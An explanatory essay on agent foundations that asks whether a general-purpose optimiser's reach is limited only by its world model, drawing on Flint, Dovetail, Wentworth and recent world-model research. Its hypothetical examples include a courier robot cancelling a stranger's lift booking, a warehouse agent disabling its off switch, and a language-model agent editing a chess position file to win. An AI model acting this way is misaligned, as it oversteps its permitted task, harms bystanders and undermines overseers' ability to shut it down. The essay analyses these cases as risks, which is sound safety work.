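# Agent structure and the reach of general-purpose optimisers

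## What agents are, and the claim about their reach

In AI safety theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting the outcome of each and ranking those outcomes by its values. A person planning a holiday is an agent in this sense, unlike a ball rolling downhill. Researchers in agent foundations study such systems in the abstract to learn what all agents have in common and why an artificial one might be dangerous.

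One suggested source of the danger is the range of things an agent can aim at. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group led by Alex Altair, holds that an agent can aim at anything its internal model of the world can represent. Most other things that push the world in some direction act on only one small part of it. Judging the claim requires a working idea of what it means to push the world in some direction, which is usually called optimisation.

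### Optimisation

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. The broad set is called the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. For example, a crew of builders in a closed chamber, together with their materials and a blueprint, form an optimising system. If someone knocks out a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day.

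Flint's smallest example is a few lines of code that find the square root of two. The program starts from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly takes small steps downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero where x² = 2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step starts correcting from the new value. The basin is narrower than the one Flint gives, which is every number the computer can store. With the step size in the code, a small negative guess moves to minus the square root of two, and a guess above about 22 overshoots by more each time and never settles. These limits are consistent with Flint's statement elsewhere in the essay that every basin has an edge.

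Many things fail the test. Nudging one billiard ball while the balls are still bouncing changes where they come to rest. A satellite pushed out of its orbit takes up a new one and doesn't tend to return. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water also starts there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and water that gets out doesn't go back in.

Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) replaces the target set with a ranking of every state the system could be in. The system optimises when its state climbs the ranking over time. Nothing inside the system has to represent the ranking. For a space probe that rolls into a crater, the ranking is just "lower is better", and nobody thinks the probe has preferences. If one also assigns a probability to each state beforehand, one can count in bits how far up a state sits:

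Ω(x) = −log₂ P(a state ranks at least as high as x)

If we toss three coins and rank the results by the number of heads, three heads has a probability of 1/8, so it scores 3 bits. Two or more heads has a probability of 1/2, so two heads scores 1 bit. One head scores only about 0.19 bits, because seven of the eight possible results have at least one head. A process that turned one head into three would have done about 2.8 bits of optimising.

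Any system qualifies as a superb optimiser if the ranking is defined afterwards to match the path it took. Altair admits this in a reply to a reader who had suggested that a solar flare might qualify, and says that another of his drafts solves the problem. Flint's robustness requirement already rules out the simplest version of this loophole, since billiard balls don't return to their old resting places after a nudge. Altair is happy to count the solar flare as an optimiser, because he wants optimisation to be the weak, inclusive concept, with agents as a special and more dangerous kind of optimiser.

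### A ball, a thermostat, a chess program and a person

A ball in a valley still gets to the bottom after a shove, but a barrier across the slope stops it. Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and the combined system copes with the barrier because the robot lifts the ball over it. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, since flipping a sign in its code would make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this property retargetability, meaning that a tiny physical change gives an equally robust system with a different target. The ball and valley alone have none of it, and a tree has only a little, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

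A thermostat is more agent-like than the ball. It senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and keeps the room near 20 degrees through a cold night. Anyone can retarget it by turning the dial, but only to another temperature. It doesn't need to predict anything, because reacting to the current reading is enough.

A chess program chooses its moves by prediction. It represents the position, works out which positions could follow from each legal move, scores them, and plays the move that leads to the best one. Reversing the scoring makes a simple program of this kind look for ways to lose, with the rest of its code unchanged. The best programs beat every human player, but an ordinary chess program has no move that would stop someone from unplugging the computer, and it can't represent that possibility.

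Altair describes how a person fixing a tractor would look to an observer with no background knowledge. The person reads a manual, then drives to a shop and picks up an oddly shaped piece of metal. Some time later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. Only the person's understanding of how the world works connects the manual and the piece of metal to the corn, and that understanding covers tractors, shops, weather, other people and much else.

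Strength and breadth need separate words, because a chess program can have great strength but little breadth. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* also separates them, since a system may optimise along only a few dimensions of the world's state and still be arbitrarily strong along those. The group calls the breadth the "domain of optimization". A shorter word is reach, meaning the features of the world that a system can steer on purpose. A chess program also warms the room it runs in, but the room's temperature is outside its reach because the warming is an unintended side effect. Dovetail hopes that people could build very powerful optimisers safely by keeping their reach narrow, much as engineers handle dangerous amounts of electrical energy by keeping it inside wires.

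### The parts of an agent

According to Dovetail's *Agent*, agent structure consists of:

- a boundary between the system and its environment
- channels for input and output
- a world model, the part that predicts what follows from the system's possible actions
- a representation of values
- a process, such as planning or search, that uses the values and the world model to choose actions

The chess program has all of these in simple form. The thermostat has a boundary, channels and arguably a value (the setting on the dial), but it has no model and no search process.

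Dovetail's *World model* treats an agent's world model as an approximation that the agent usually has to learn. The agent starts with a class of possible worlds and shifts its confidence among them as observations come in. The agent's values have to contain more than a ranking of states. To choose between an even chance of its best or third-best outcome and a near-certainty of its second-best, the agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function provides this by assigning a number to each outcome.

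Flint would probably be wary of the boundary because, on Flint's account, it makes no sense to ask which part of a tree optimises and which part is optimised. Dovetail partly addresses this worry by allowing the boundary to be fuzzy and the model to blend into the planning.

Dovetail's argument for these parts begins with what it is supposed to explain, a system that strongly optimises the world and would do so in any of a wide variety of environments. A sequence of actions that moves the world up the ranking in one environment could move it down in another. For example, if a valve's handle turns left to open in half of all plants and right in the other half, an operator who always turns it left will fail in half of them. So a system that succeeds reliably has to take in information about which environment it is in and act differently depending on what it finds. Dovetail concludes that the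 system must have some kind of model of its environment.

This argument implies inputs, outputs and some internal state that differs between environments. It doesn't obviously imply a model that predicts consequences, since a thermostat distinguishes a cold room from a warm one without predicting anything. It also gives no reason to expect separately represented values or a search. For those, Dovetail relies on looser considerations, chiefly that several lines of research have converged on the same concept of an agent.

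### Behaviour, structure and agents that fail

This account defines agents by what is inside them. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* explains this choice by distinguishing a system's behaviour, which is only its mapping from observations to actions, from its structure, which is the mechanism that produces the mapping. For example, quicksort and bubble sort both sort a list and give the same output, but they use different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it.

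The distinction between agent structure and agent-like behaviour matters for judging danger because testers see a system's behaviour on only some inputs. A system that acts like an agent on those inputs may act differently on others, but Dovetail holds that a system with agent structure will go on acting like an agent. In his talk *What "structure" is and why it matters* (2024), Altair gave an extreme example of behaviour without the structure, a lookup table that lists the ideal action for every possible sequence of observations. The table would behave perfectly without being an agent, but nobody could build it because its size grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* is about the open conjecture that agent-like behaviour makes agent structure likely in more practical systems.

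The opposite case is structure without the behaviour. Dovetail's *Unsuccessful agents* starts from a real implementation of a utility maximiser, an algorithm built to pick whichever action has the highest expected utility, and puts it in situations where it cannot succeed. The algorithm might have no inputs or outputs, or it might have plenty of both but be unable to observe anything that bears on its values. It might be restricted to a class of models too poor to approximate its world, or face an environment that works out the algorithm's goal and does the opposite. Dovetail still counts the algorithm as an agent even though it achieves nothing. Researchers who define agents by their behaviour would consider that nearly a contradiction.

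By Flint's definition, a maximiser with no outputs does not make its surroundings into an optimising system, because the world doesn't drift towards the maximiser's targets from any starting state. So, strictly speaking, some agents are not optimisers. Dovetail regards this as an edge case in an otherwise robust generalisation, which seems fair for classification, but the exception causes more trouble for the claim about reach.

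### The claim

Dovetail's *Agents are dangerous* claims that agent structure includes general-purpose search, a process that takes in any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that scores well on it. This means that an agent's "domain of optimization is only limited by its world model". The paper adds that whether a given agent is dangerous depends on its capabilities and on how well its values match people's. It also says it is "very unclear" what happens to the domain when agent structure is only approximate, which is a large concession because the parts are likely to be blurry in anything people actually build.

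The claim has modest credentials. Altair, in *About this wiki*, describes the whole site as a work in progress, says that he wrote all of it at its creation, and asks readers to take its statements about agents and optimisation as opinion. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* concedes that the case for existential risk from AI still rests on conceptual arguments, and the group hopes to turn parts of that case into theorems. For the claim about reach it offers no theorem, only a few sentences of informal reasoning. Those sentences don't number their premises, but the argument appears to need the following:

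1. The search can take as its goal anything that the world model can express.
2. It can use as a means anything in the model that bears on the goal, whether or not the designers had it in mind.
3. Nothing else in the structure narrows what the agent can aim at, so only the model bounds its reach.
4. The wider an agent's reach, the more harm it can do if its values are misaligned, that is, if they differ from what people want.

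In the premise about goals, Dovetail says only that an agent can "potentially" choose to aim for a situation that its model can express. At any given moment, an agent has particular values and doesn't pursue everything it can imagine. For an agent with a fixed goal, the claim about reach rests mostly on the premise about means. Suppose an agent's only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked, and its model includes suppliers, managers and its own off switch. Each of these is a possible means to that goal. The premise holds by construction for the ideal agent in Altair's talk, because that agent considers every possible action and calculates the implications in every possible world. But Altair calls this algorithm totally impractical. Real searches skip most of the options, so it is unclear how far the premise applies to them.

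The claim that only the model limits an agent's "domain of optimization" is false if the phrase means what the agent can actually steer. Sensors, actuators and opponents limit that domain too. A maximiser with no outputs, for example, is unsuccessful however rich its model, because it steers nothing. The claim is much more plausible if it means that the model sets the outer limit of what the agent can try to bring about, while the agent's capabilities and circumstances determine how much of that it achieves.

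The claim that an agent is limited only by its model implies that it cannot aim at something the model cannot represent. It can still go beyond its task domain, the part of the world in which its designers or users expect it to act. The warehouse agent would do so by disabling its off switch, which its model already includes.

An agent might still go beyond its present model in two ways, and both need testing. It may affect things the model leaves out, as the chess program does when it warms the room. It may also learn to aim at those things, since agents typically build their models from experience. Dovetail points out that an agent that happened to receive the right observations could start to model itself, and could then aim to change its own architecture.

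## How general-purpose search acts across domains

The claim about reach depends on general-purpose search, but Dovetail gives little detail about how such a search works. John Wentworth explains this more fully in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

### From a goal to a plan

Wentworth starts with a man called Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and moderating online debates. Benito did most of these tasks only once, but he did them reasonably well. People can evidently take on a new goal and work out how to achieve it. Wentworth defines the planning part of this ability only by its input, a goal, and its output, a plan. Gathering information, updating the model and carrying out the plan are separate from planning.

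This definition leaves open how the process finds the plan. Many people picture what Wentworth calls "babble and prune": generating candidate plans, discarding the bad ones and repeating. This quickly becomes impractical for whole plans as they get longer. Suppose a robot can take any of 10 actions at each step and needs a 12-step plan. There are 10¹² possible plans, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than 11 days to check them all. If the problem splits into three independent parts of four steps each, the computer has only 30,000 short plans to check and finishes in 0.03 seconds.

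Route-finding programs split problems too. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, and builds on those, rather than generating many complete routes and comparing them. Each smaller problem has the same form as the original, so the same code can solve it with a different start or end point.

This only works if the search is retargetable. Dovetail's *Optimization* lists retargetability among the measures of an optimiser's strength. In Wentworth's account, retargetability makes planning efficient because the search changes its own target many times while making one plan, although it looked like a weakness in Flint's robot.

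A general-purpose search moves from one domain to another because each requirement becomes the goal of a new search. Altair's tractor owner wants corn, which requires a working tractor, which requires a spare part, which requires a trip to a shop. A search that began with corn can therefore lead to a road map. A process that accepted only goals about corn could not search for a way to get the tractor working.

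Wentworth doesn't specify how broad the range of goals has to be. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Sourbut complained that the definition seems to include matrix inversion, a standard way to fit a line to data. The method accepts almost any set of data and returns the best fit without comparing options. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that do compare them. The example also shows that a process can accept endless problems of a single kind, which would give it hardly any reach.

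### Shortcuts that carry over between goals

A search also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Most heuristics are specialised. Heading towards the destination helps in finding a route but not in moderating an online debate. If people had to learn a new set of heuristics from scratch for each new goal, nobody could do Benito's job. Wentworth gives two reasons why people can.

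One is that a search can make its own heuristics. The best-understood method is problem relaxation, which has four steps:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore most of the constraints.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use its solution as a guide to the full problem.

Relaxing a maze means ignoring its walls, so the shortest path becomes a straight line to the exit, and its length is easy to calculate. For each opening, A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, adds this straight-line distance to the walking distance from the start, then explores the opening with the lowest total. For example, if opening A is 10 metres' walk from the start and 25 metres in a straight line from the exit, and opening B is 18 metres from the start and 12 from the exit, the totals are 35 and 30, so A* tries B first. If the corridor beyond B bends away from the exit and its total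 rises above 35, A* goes back to opening A. Walls can make a path longer but never shorter, so the straight line never overestimates the distance left. This guarantees that A* finds the shortest route if there is one.

Wentworth plans a shopping trip by first relaxing the problem, ignoring every constraint except time. His calendar is crowded and there are a dozen shops around town, so he finds a free slot before he thinks about where to go. Then he adds the other constraints back. For instance, frozen food has to get home quickly, which favours a slot near the end of the day.

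The other reason is that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. Someone with the same plans but plenty of free time doesn't need to. Wentworth attributes this to constraints that stay the same across goals, such as the laws of physics, human laws and limits on money and time. The same few constraints are often the bottleneck for many goals. Relaxation turns constraints into heuristics, so the heuristics also carry over from goal to goal. A search can also store its solutions to common subproblems and reuse them.

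Giving an agent a new goal should therefore usually be easier than giving it a new environment. A courier that has learned its way around a city could switch from parcels to passengers and keep most of its shortcuts. If its model then grew to include the stock market, those shortcuts would be useless there, and the search would have to make new ones. An agent that couldn't make new shortcuts would search well only in its old domain, even if its model covered many others. As Wentworth says, relaxation proves that general methods for making heuristics are possible. But his worked examples are mazes, road trips and shopping, and they don't show how well the method works in a large and unfamiliar domain.

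Some of this is already routine in automated planning, where researchers write programs that aren't built for any particular subject. Heuristics for these programs have their own workshop series (*Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Heuristics and Search for Domain-independent Planning*, 2016). Each program receives a goal and a description of the possible actions. The same planner can route parcels or schedule machines, depending on the description, but its plans can't use anything the description leaves out. This fits Dovetail's claim well, although someone has to write the description.

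### The choice rule

An ideal agent's way of choosing fits into one line. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* names the utility maximiser as the most common model of such an agent. Its rule is:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action (or a whole plan) from the set available to the agent, and o is an outcome the model can represent. P(o | a) is the probability the model assigns to the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, a*.

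The rule sums over every outcome in the model, and an outcome affects the choice only through its probability and utility. The rule has no term for domains, so a designer who wants the agent to leave part of the world alone has to build that into the actions, the model or the utilities.

The rule adds no restriction to a particular domain, but it doesn't create wide reach either, because the actions, outcomes and utilities it uses can all be specific to one domain. A chess program can follow exactly this rule and still be limited to chess, since its actions are legal moves, its outcomes are positions and its utilities are scores for positions.

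The rule also makes choosing look easier than it is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action assume an agent that stands outside its environment and knows how the environment will respond. A real agent is part of its environment and has to rely on a model small enough to fit inside the agent. The probabilities in the rule come from that model and may be wrong.

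### A courier robot

Suppose a courier robot has to take a parcel to the top floor of an office block by noon. It assigns a utility of 1 to delivery by noon and 0 to anything else, so the expected utility of a plan is the chance that the parcel arrives in time. The robot has a wireless link to the building's computer, which it uses to call the lift.

In its first model, the robot has two plans. Taking the stairs has a 0.6 chance of success and taking the lift has a 0.7 chance, because sometimes the lift doesn't come. The robot therefore takes the lift.

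Over the following weeks, the robot learns why the lift sometimes doesn't come. People can book it in advance, and the robot could cancel a booking by sending a message over its wireless link. Its second model therefore contains a third plan:

| Plan | Chance of success, first model | Chance of success, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the stairs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take the lift | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cancel a stranger's booking, then take the lift | not represented | 0.95 |

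The robot cancels the booking. Only its model has changed, while its goal, search and hardware are the same. Yet the robot now acts on the booking system, which its designers may never have considered part of a courier's job. The harm to the stranger doesn't affect the choice because the utility function doesn't include it.

An exact maximiser would find this plan by checking every possible plan. A more practical search could find it by splitting up the problem. The lift is the faster way up but may be busy, so "the lift is free at 11.50" becomes the goal of a new search, which finds the booking system. A search limited to routes through the building would miss the plan even with the second model. So whether an agent can use everything in its model as a means depends on how it searches.

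More knowledge doesn't always lead an agent to act in more domains. If the model also predicted that a cancellation would bring a security guard, the third plan might score only 0.4, and the robot would go back to simply taking the lift. A different goal would also change the result. If the goal were "the person who booked the lift gets it on time" instead of delivery by noon, the same search and model would lead the robot to leave the booking alone and keep out of the lift.

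A robot that follows the fixed rule "take the lift" would do as well as the first version of the courier. Even if its memory held a complete description of the booking system, it would still take the lift, because nothing in it uses the description to choose an action. According to *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, another essay from the same community, fixed heuristics are enough for a limited domain, where a system can be little more than a lookup table, but a system that has to cope with any new domain must be able to produce new heuristics.

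A robot that follows a fixed rule could also interfere with bookings if an engineer who knew about them rewrote the rule as "cancel a booking, then take the lift". But then a person would have found the plan and decided to use it. A searching robot can start interfering with bookings without anyone deciding that it should, or even noticing.

### Searching a model and steering the world

The figure of 0.95 comes from the robot's model, which may not match the building. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A selection process tries options, gets a score for each and eventually outputs one, and only the final output matters. Demski's first example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that keeps trying new candidate solutions in search of better ones. A control process gets only one attempt, and each action affects what it can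 do next. A heat-seeking missile is a control process because it has only one flight.

A controller can work without search. A thermostat does, and Demski suspects a guided missile does too, since it may have a simple model of where its target is but probably steers by a formula. Selection can also work without a model, as natural selection does by trying out its options in the real world. A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller in the game, where it can't take a move back, and it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to make very powerful controllers.

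The courier has the same design. It did well as a selector because it found the best plan in its model, but it has succeeded as a controller only if the parcel arrives by noon. If the building's computer ignores cancellations from robots, the real chance of success is still about 0.7, and the robot was never able to affect the booking system. One reader of Demski's essay commented that a system whose model doesn't match the world may search for plans internally and still fail to optimise anything around it.

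Demski accepts that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model allows, which is close to Dovetail's claim. But this describes selection, and an agent with a good model can't necessarily control what the model represents. Demski presents the distinction between selection and control as rough, and admits at the end of the essay to being "somewhat confused" about it. The distinction is clear enough in cases like the courier's, where the model may not match the building.

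### Other limits on reach

The model supplies the probabilities for the choice rule, but the rule also needs a set of actions, a way to find the best one and a utility function. Each of these can also limit an agent's reach.

Without its wireless link, the courier couldn't cancel a booking however well it understood the system. Dovetail's definition of an agent includes this limit, since it counts output channels among the agent's parts. But an agent can sometimes get around the limit because its actions can have indirect effects. A courier with a loudspeaker and no link could ask a passer-by to cancel the booking. What an agent can do with a few simple outputs depends partly on how much it knows about the things they affect.

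Computing time limits what a search can achieve. Demski observes that a clever search is itself a kind of controller, since each option it evaluates uses up processing power that it can't get back. If a courier needs until one o'clock to work out the best way to deliver by noon, it will miss the deadline. Dovetail allows for this limit in one of the versions of an ideal agent it suggests, the ideal polynomial-time agent, which is the best agent whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. On its page about world models, Dovetail also names planning or search, alongside learning, as a main factor in an agent's capabilities.

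The goal limits what an agent changes, because it gives the agent no reason to make most of the changes it could make. The courier could cancel all of next week's bookings, but that wouldn't make delivery by noon today any more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses how reasons for an end "transmit" to the means. The courier's only reason to change the booking system comes from its reason to deliver the parcel, so it has no reason to make changes that wouldn't help with the delivery. This limit offers little protection if most of the agent's surroundings affect the goal in some way.

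These limits matter less if Dovetail's claim is only about what an agent could aim for. If someone can change the agent's goal, add any hardware it lacks and wait as long as the calculation takes, the only limit left is the agent's model. The claim is then nearly true by definition. But no actual agent is in that position, and anyone judging the danger from a particular agent needs to know about the other limits too.

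### Hard problems and tangled models

Wentworth argues that a general-purpose search only has to handle a broad range of problems, ideally the ones that come up in some realistic environment. He accepts the objection that no search can solve every problem. Even solving every problem with a short description would be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

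More computing power may not remove this limit. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* (2021) reports a mathematical result on why gradient descent, the most widely used method for finding a function's largest or smallest values, can't solve some kinds of problem quickly. In *Limits of Optimization* (2024), Carissimo and Korecki criticise the belief that a bigger and more powerful method would surely succeed where optimisation has failed. They know of no proof of this and see good reasons to doubt it. They are particularly concerned with complex and open social systems. If they are right, an agent might be unable to steer an office's politics even if its model covered all of them.

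Hardness limits what an agent can achieve, but it doesn't keep the agent inside its task domain. For example, finding the shortest route for a van with 200 deliveries is a textbook hard problem and what people would want a courier to work on, while cancelling a booking is easy and falls outside the job. An agent that finds its task hard may even have more to gain from an easy trick in another domain.

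The form of the model poses a harder problem. In the example of the 12-step plan, splitting the problem cut the number of plans to check from 10¹² to 30,000 only because the three parts were independent. If every choice in one part affected what would work in the others, the program couldn't plan each part separately and would have to go back to checking full 12-step plans. A model might cover the booking system but mix it so thoroughly with everything else that the search couldn't pick out "the lift is free" as a goal.

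Leon Lang raised a related doubt in a comment on Wentworth's essay about whether "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since a system seems to need a natural way of breaking up problems before it can follow the instruction. Lang also asked whether solving each subproblem still comes down to generating options and checking them, as when a computer searches a database for open shops.

Wentworth answered the question about generating and checking by saying that trial and error scales very badly with the number of dimensions of a problem. It is therefore fine for small subproblems, and most of the work lies in reducing the big problem to small ones. This is a good answer, but it makes the doubt about breaking up problems more pressing, because so much depends on the reduction.

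The essay contains a possible answer to that doubt. Wentworth suggests that most distant parts of the world affect each other only through a small amount of summary information, because noise wipes out the rest. The courier needs to know whether the stranger will be using the lift at 11.50, but nothing about the meeting the stranger is going to. If most of the world is like this, problems often have natural places to split, and an accurate model could reflect them. If true, this hypothesis makes a usable split likely to exist, but it doesn't show that any particular system has found it or that training produces such models and searches.

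The claim about reach therefore needs to cover four limits. An agent can steer a feature of the world on purpose only if its model represents that feature accurately enough and in a form its search can use. Its available actions must also be able to influence the feature, its search must be able to find a plan in the time it has, and its goal must give it a reason to act. None of these limits has to match the task domain.

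## What a world model covers, and what happens outside it

An agent needs more than facts about something to steer it. The courier robot's second model covered the building's booking system. It distinguished a booked lift from a free one, predicted that a cancellation would free the lift, and connected a free lift to a parcel arriving by noon. The plan to cancel a stranger's booking needs all three. If the robot couldn't tell whether the lift was booked, it wouldn't know when to cancel. If it could see the bookings but couldn't predict that a message would change them, it would treat them as outside its control. If it didn't connect a free lift to a faster delivery, it would have no reason to send the message.

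Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The courier's model can leave out the lift's motor and cables, because they make no difference to which plan is best.

### What researchers mean by "world model"

Many systems that researchers call world models meet only one or two of these requirements. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that surveys more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that a computer vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its video frames look, while a researcher who trains agents by reward asks whether it helps the agents do their tasks.

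In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give one of the least demanding definitions of a world model. They require a network's internal state to contain a simplified picture of the world that a simple function can read out. In their main example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room, and its world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. They also count a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, because one of its neurons tracks whether the reviewer was pleased. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so a network can satisfy their definition just by distinguishing states.

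Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn which events tend to follow others, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an action. A passive model trained on a year of lift footage could forecast the lunchtime rush and still be useless for predicting the effect of a cancellation.

Chu and colleagues propose three levels. A "predictor" forecasts one step ahead. A "simulator" chains these steps together, and its forecasts must stay usable over many steps, change correctly when the action changes, and obey the laws of the domain. An "evolver" also revises its own model when the evidence contradicts it. An agent that plans several steps ahead needs something like a simulator, and attractive output doesn't prove that it has one. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, warns that a video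 generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable as a basis for control.

A good simulator may have no connection to a goal, as in Chu and colleagues' example of a weather emulator with no planner attached. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes one way to connect a world model to a goal. A language model proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each, and the system estimates how valuable each predicted situation is for the task. The system needs these estimates to choose among the actions.

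*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the connection between predicting and acting can be loose. The researchers trained a small language model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. One version earned rewards for correctly predicting what it would observe after an action. A second had the same training, except that the observations it was rewarded for predicting came from unrelated moments in the data. A third got its rewards by coin flip. The table gives the results when the prompt listed the available actions.

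| Training | Correct predictions | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

The version trained on mismatched observations made far worse predictions than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. In one episode it held an apple in front of an open microwave, reasoned that heating wouldn't work because there was no apple inside, tried it anyway, and succeeded. Che and colleagues found that all the trained versions considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less, whatever they had learned about the household. When the researchers removed the list of actions, the version with the most accurate predictions solved the fewest tasks of the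 three.

Accurate training did raise the success rate per attempt by a few points, so the knowledge helped. The model was also small, and the predictions it wrote when asked may not be the ones that guided its choices. Still, a test of what an agent can predict isn't enough to determine what it can steer.

### Task, training data and model

An agent's task domain can differ from what its training data cover and from what its model represents. The courier's task domain is corridors, stairs and parcels, but its training data might accidentally include logs of the building's network traffic. Its model could then come to represent the booking system, even though nobody decided that it should.

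The model can also cover less than the data. Training may discard whatever doesn't help with prediction, such as the subject of the stranger's meeting. Some things never get into the data. The Shanghai team argues that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world, and that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed collection of data. They treat this limit as a premise and don't prove it. For it to hold, "data" must also include what some systems produce themselves. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), *AlphaZero* and *Leela Chess Zero* learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against themselves, with no prior knowledge except the rules.

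Language models are trained on unusually broad data. Zhu observes that internet text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a network trained to predict the next word can learn something about what actions do. A company may then choose a narrow task domain for the network, such as answering questions about phone bills, but the training text has already determined most of what the network represents. A narrow task domain is therefore weak evidence about an agent's reach.

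### A chess engine and a language-model agent

For a conventional chess engine, the three domains are nearly the same. IBM's *Deep Blue*, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined handwritten rules for scoring positions with a deep search through possible moves. Newer engines learn the scoring, but they still search through positions. The engines' version of the game, which *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) calls a "reduced, abstracted world", doesn't include the computer that runs the engine.

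Now suppose a language-model agent has the same job of beating a strong chess opponent, but makes its moves by typing commands on a computer. Its task domain is still chess, but its world model may well include the computer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained to predict what an agent will observe after each action in seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, operating systems and websites. A system with that sort of knowledge can predict both the effect of moving a bishop and the effect of editing a file.

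If the game program keeps the current position in a text file that the agent can edit, the file meets all three requirements. The agent can distinguish one position in the file from another, predict what an edit would do, and connect the edited position to winning, so editing the file is a possible way to win. An engine with permission to edit the same file would never do so, because its search only considers positions reached by legal moves.

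The agent may still not edit the file, because its search may not find that option or its values may rule it out. But an engineer who wants to prevent the edit has to do so through the agent's values, permissions or model, whereas the engine needs no such safeguard.

The system with the wider world model is usually the weaker player. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a language model built for chess finished over 600 rating points ahead of one general-purpose frontier model and over 450 ahead of another, which corresponds to expected win rates of about 97% and 95%, but it was weaker than *Leela*. *Game Arena* (2026) compared ten general-purpose models available in February 2026 and found that the weaker ones steadily lost ground as a game went on. A player that expects to lose on the board has more to gain from editing the file. If a general-purpose model's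 only goal is to win, and it estimates a 2% chance of winning by legal moves and a 90% chance by editing, the choice rule favours editing by a wide margin. *Leela* would have less to gain from editing the file, even if it could represent it.

### Side effects that the model leaves out

Every agent affects things that its model leaves out. Suppose the courier's wireless messages sometimes jam an electronic door lock on the floor below, and the courier's model doesn't include the lock. The courier then gives each plan the same score whether or not the plan would jam the lock.

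The courier could predict the harm to the stranger who lost the lift, so its designers could prevent that harm by giving some weight to the stranger's arrival time. But even excellent values wouldn't help the people behind the jammed door, because the courier can't tell which plans jam the lock.

Language-model agents can miss such effects in particular ways. Their world models usually work from a fixed prompt that describes the current situation. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic environment may be too large to describe in one prompt, so the prompt can omit evidence that bears on what happens next. The system in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) gives its world model a list of rules about what an action leaves unchanged, and instructs it not to predict any change the rules exclude.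 This is a sensible way to filter out imaginary changes, but a wrong rule will also filter out a real side effect.

Reach covers only what an agent steers on purpose, so side effects don't refute Dovetail's claim. But they qualify it in a way that matters for safety, because an agent's reach doesn't limit the damage it can do. They also complicate the idea that a wider model makes an agent more dangerous. If the courier's model included the lock, the courier could either avoid jamming it or jam it deliberately, depending on how considerate the courier was.

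Trial and error produces an awkward case in between. A reader of the forum essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* remarks that corporations keep finding ways to pay less tax without a perfect model of the world, by trying things and learning along the way. A corporation can learn that a scheme lowers its tax bill without knowing why. Similarly, the courier might notice that the lift comes sooner whenever it sends a certain message, and start sending it every day without having any concept of a booking. Its model includes its aim, a prompt lift, but not the cancelled bookings, which it now causes as reliably as if it were aiming at them. The claim still holds, since the courier would stop if the message stopped bringing the lift, whatever happened to the bookings. But a list of everything the courier represents would omit its daily cancellation of strangers' bookings.

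### How the model grows

An agent can also bring new things into its model. It often needs no curiosity to do this, because its choice rule already gives it a reason to seek information that serves its goal. Suppose the courier has a parcel for one of two towers, the label is smudged, and it has time to try only one. If it picks a tower at random, its chance of success is 0.5. If it first asks at reception, it learns which tower is right, but the delay leaves it with a 0.9 chance of arriving by noon. The courier asks, because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

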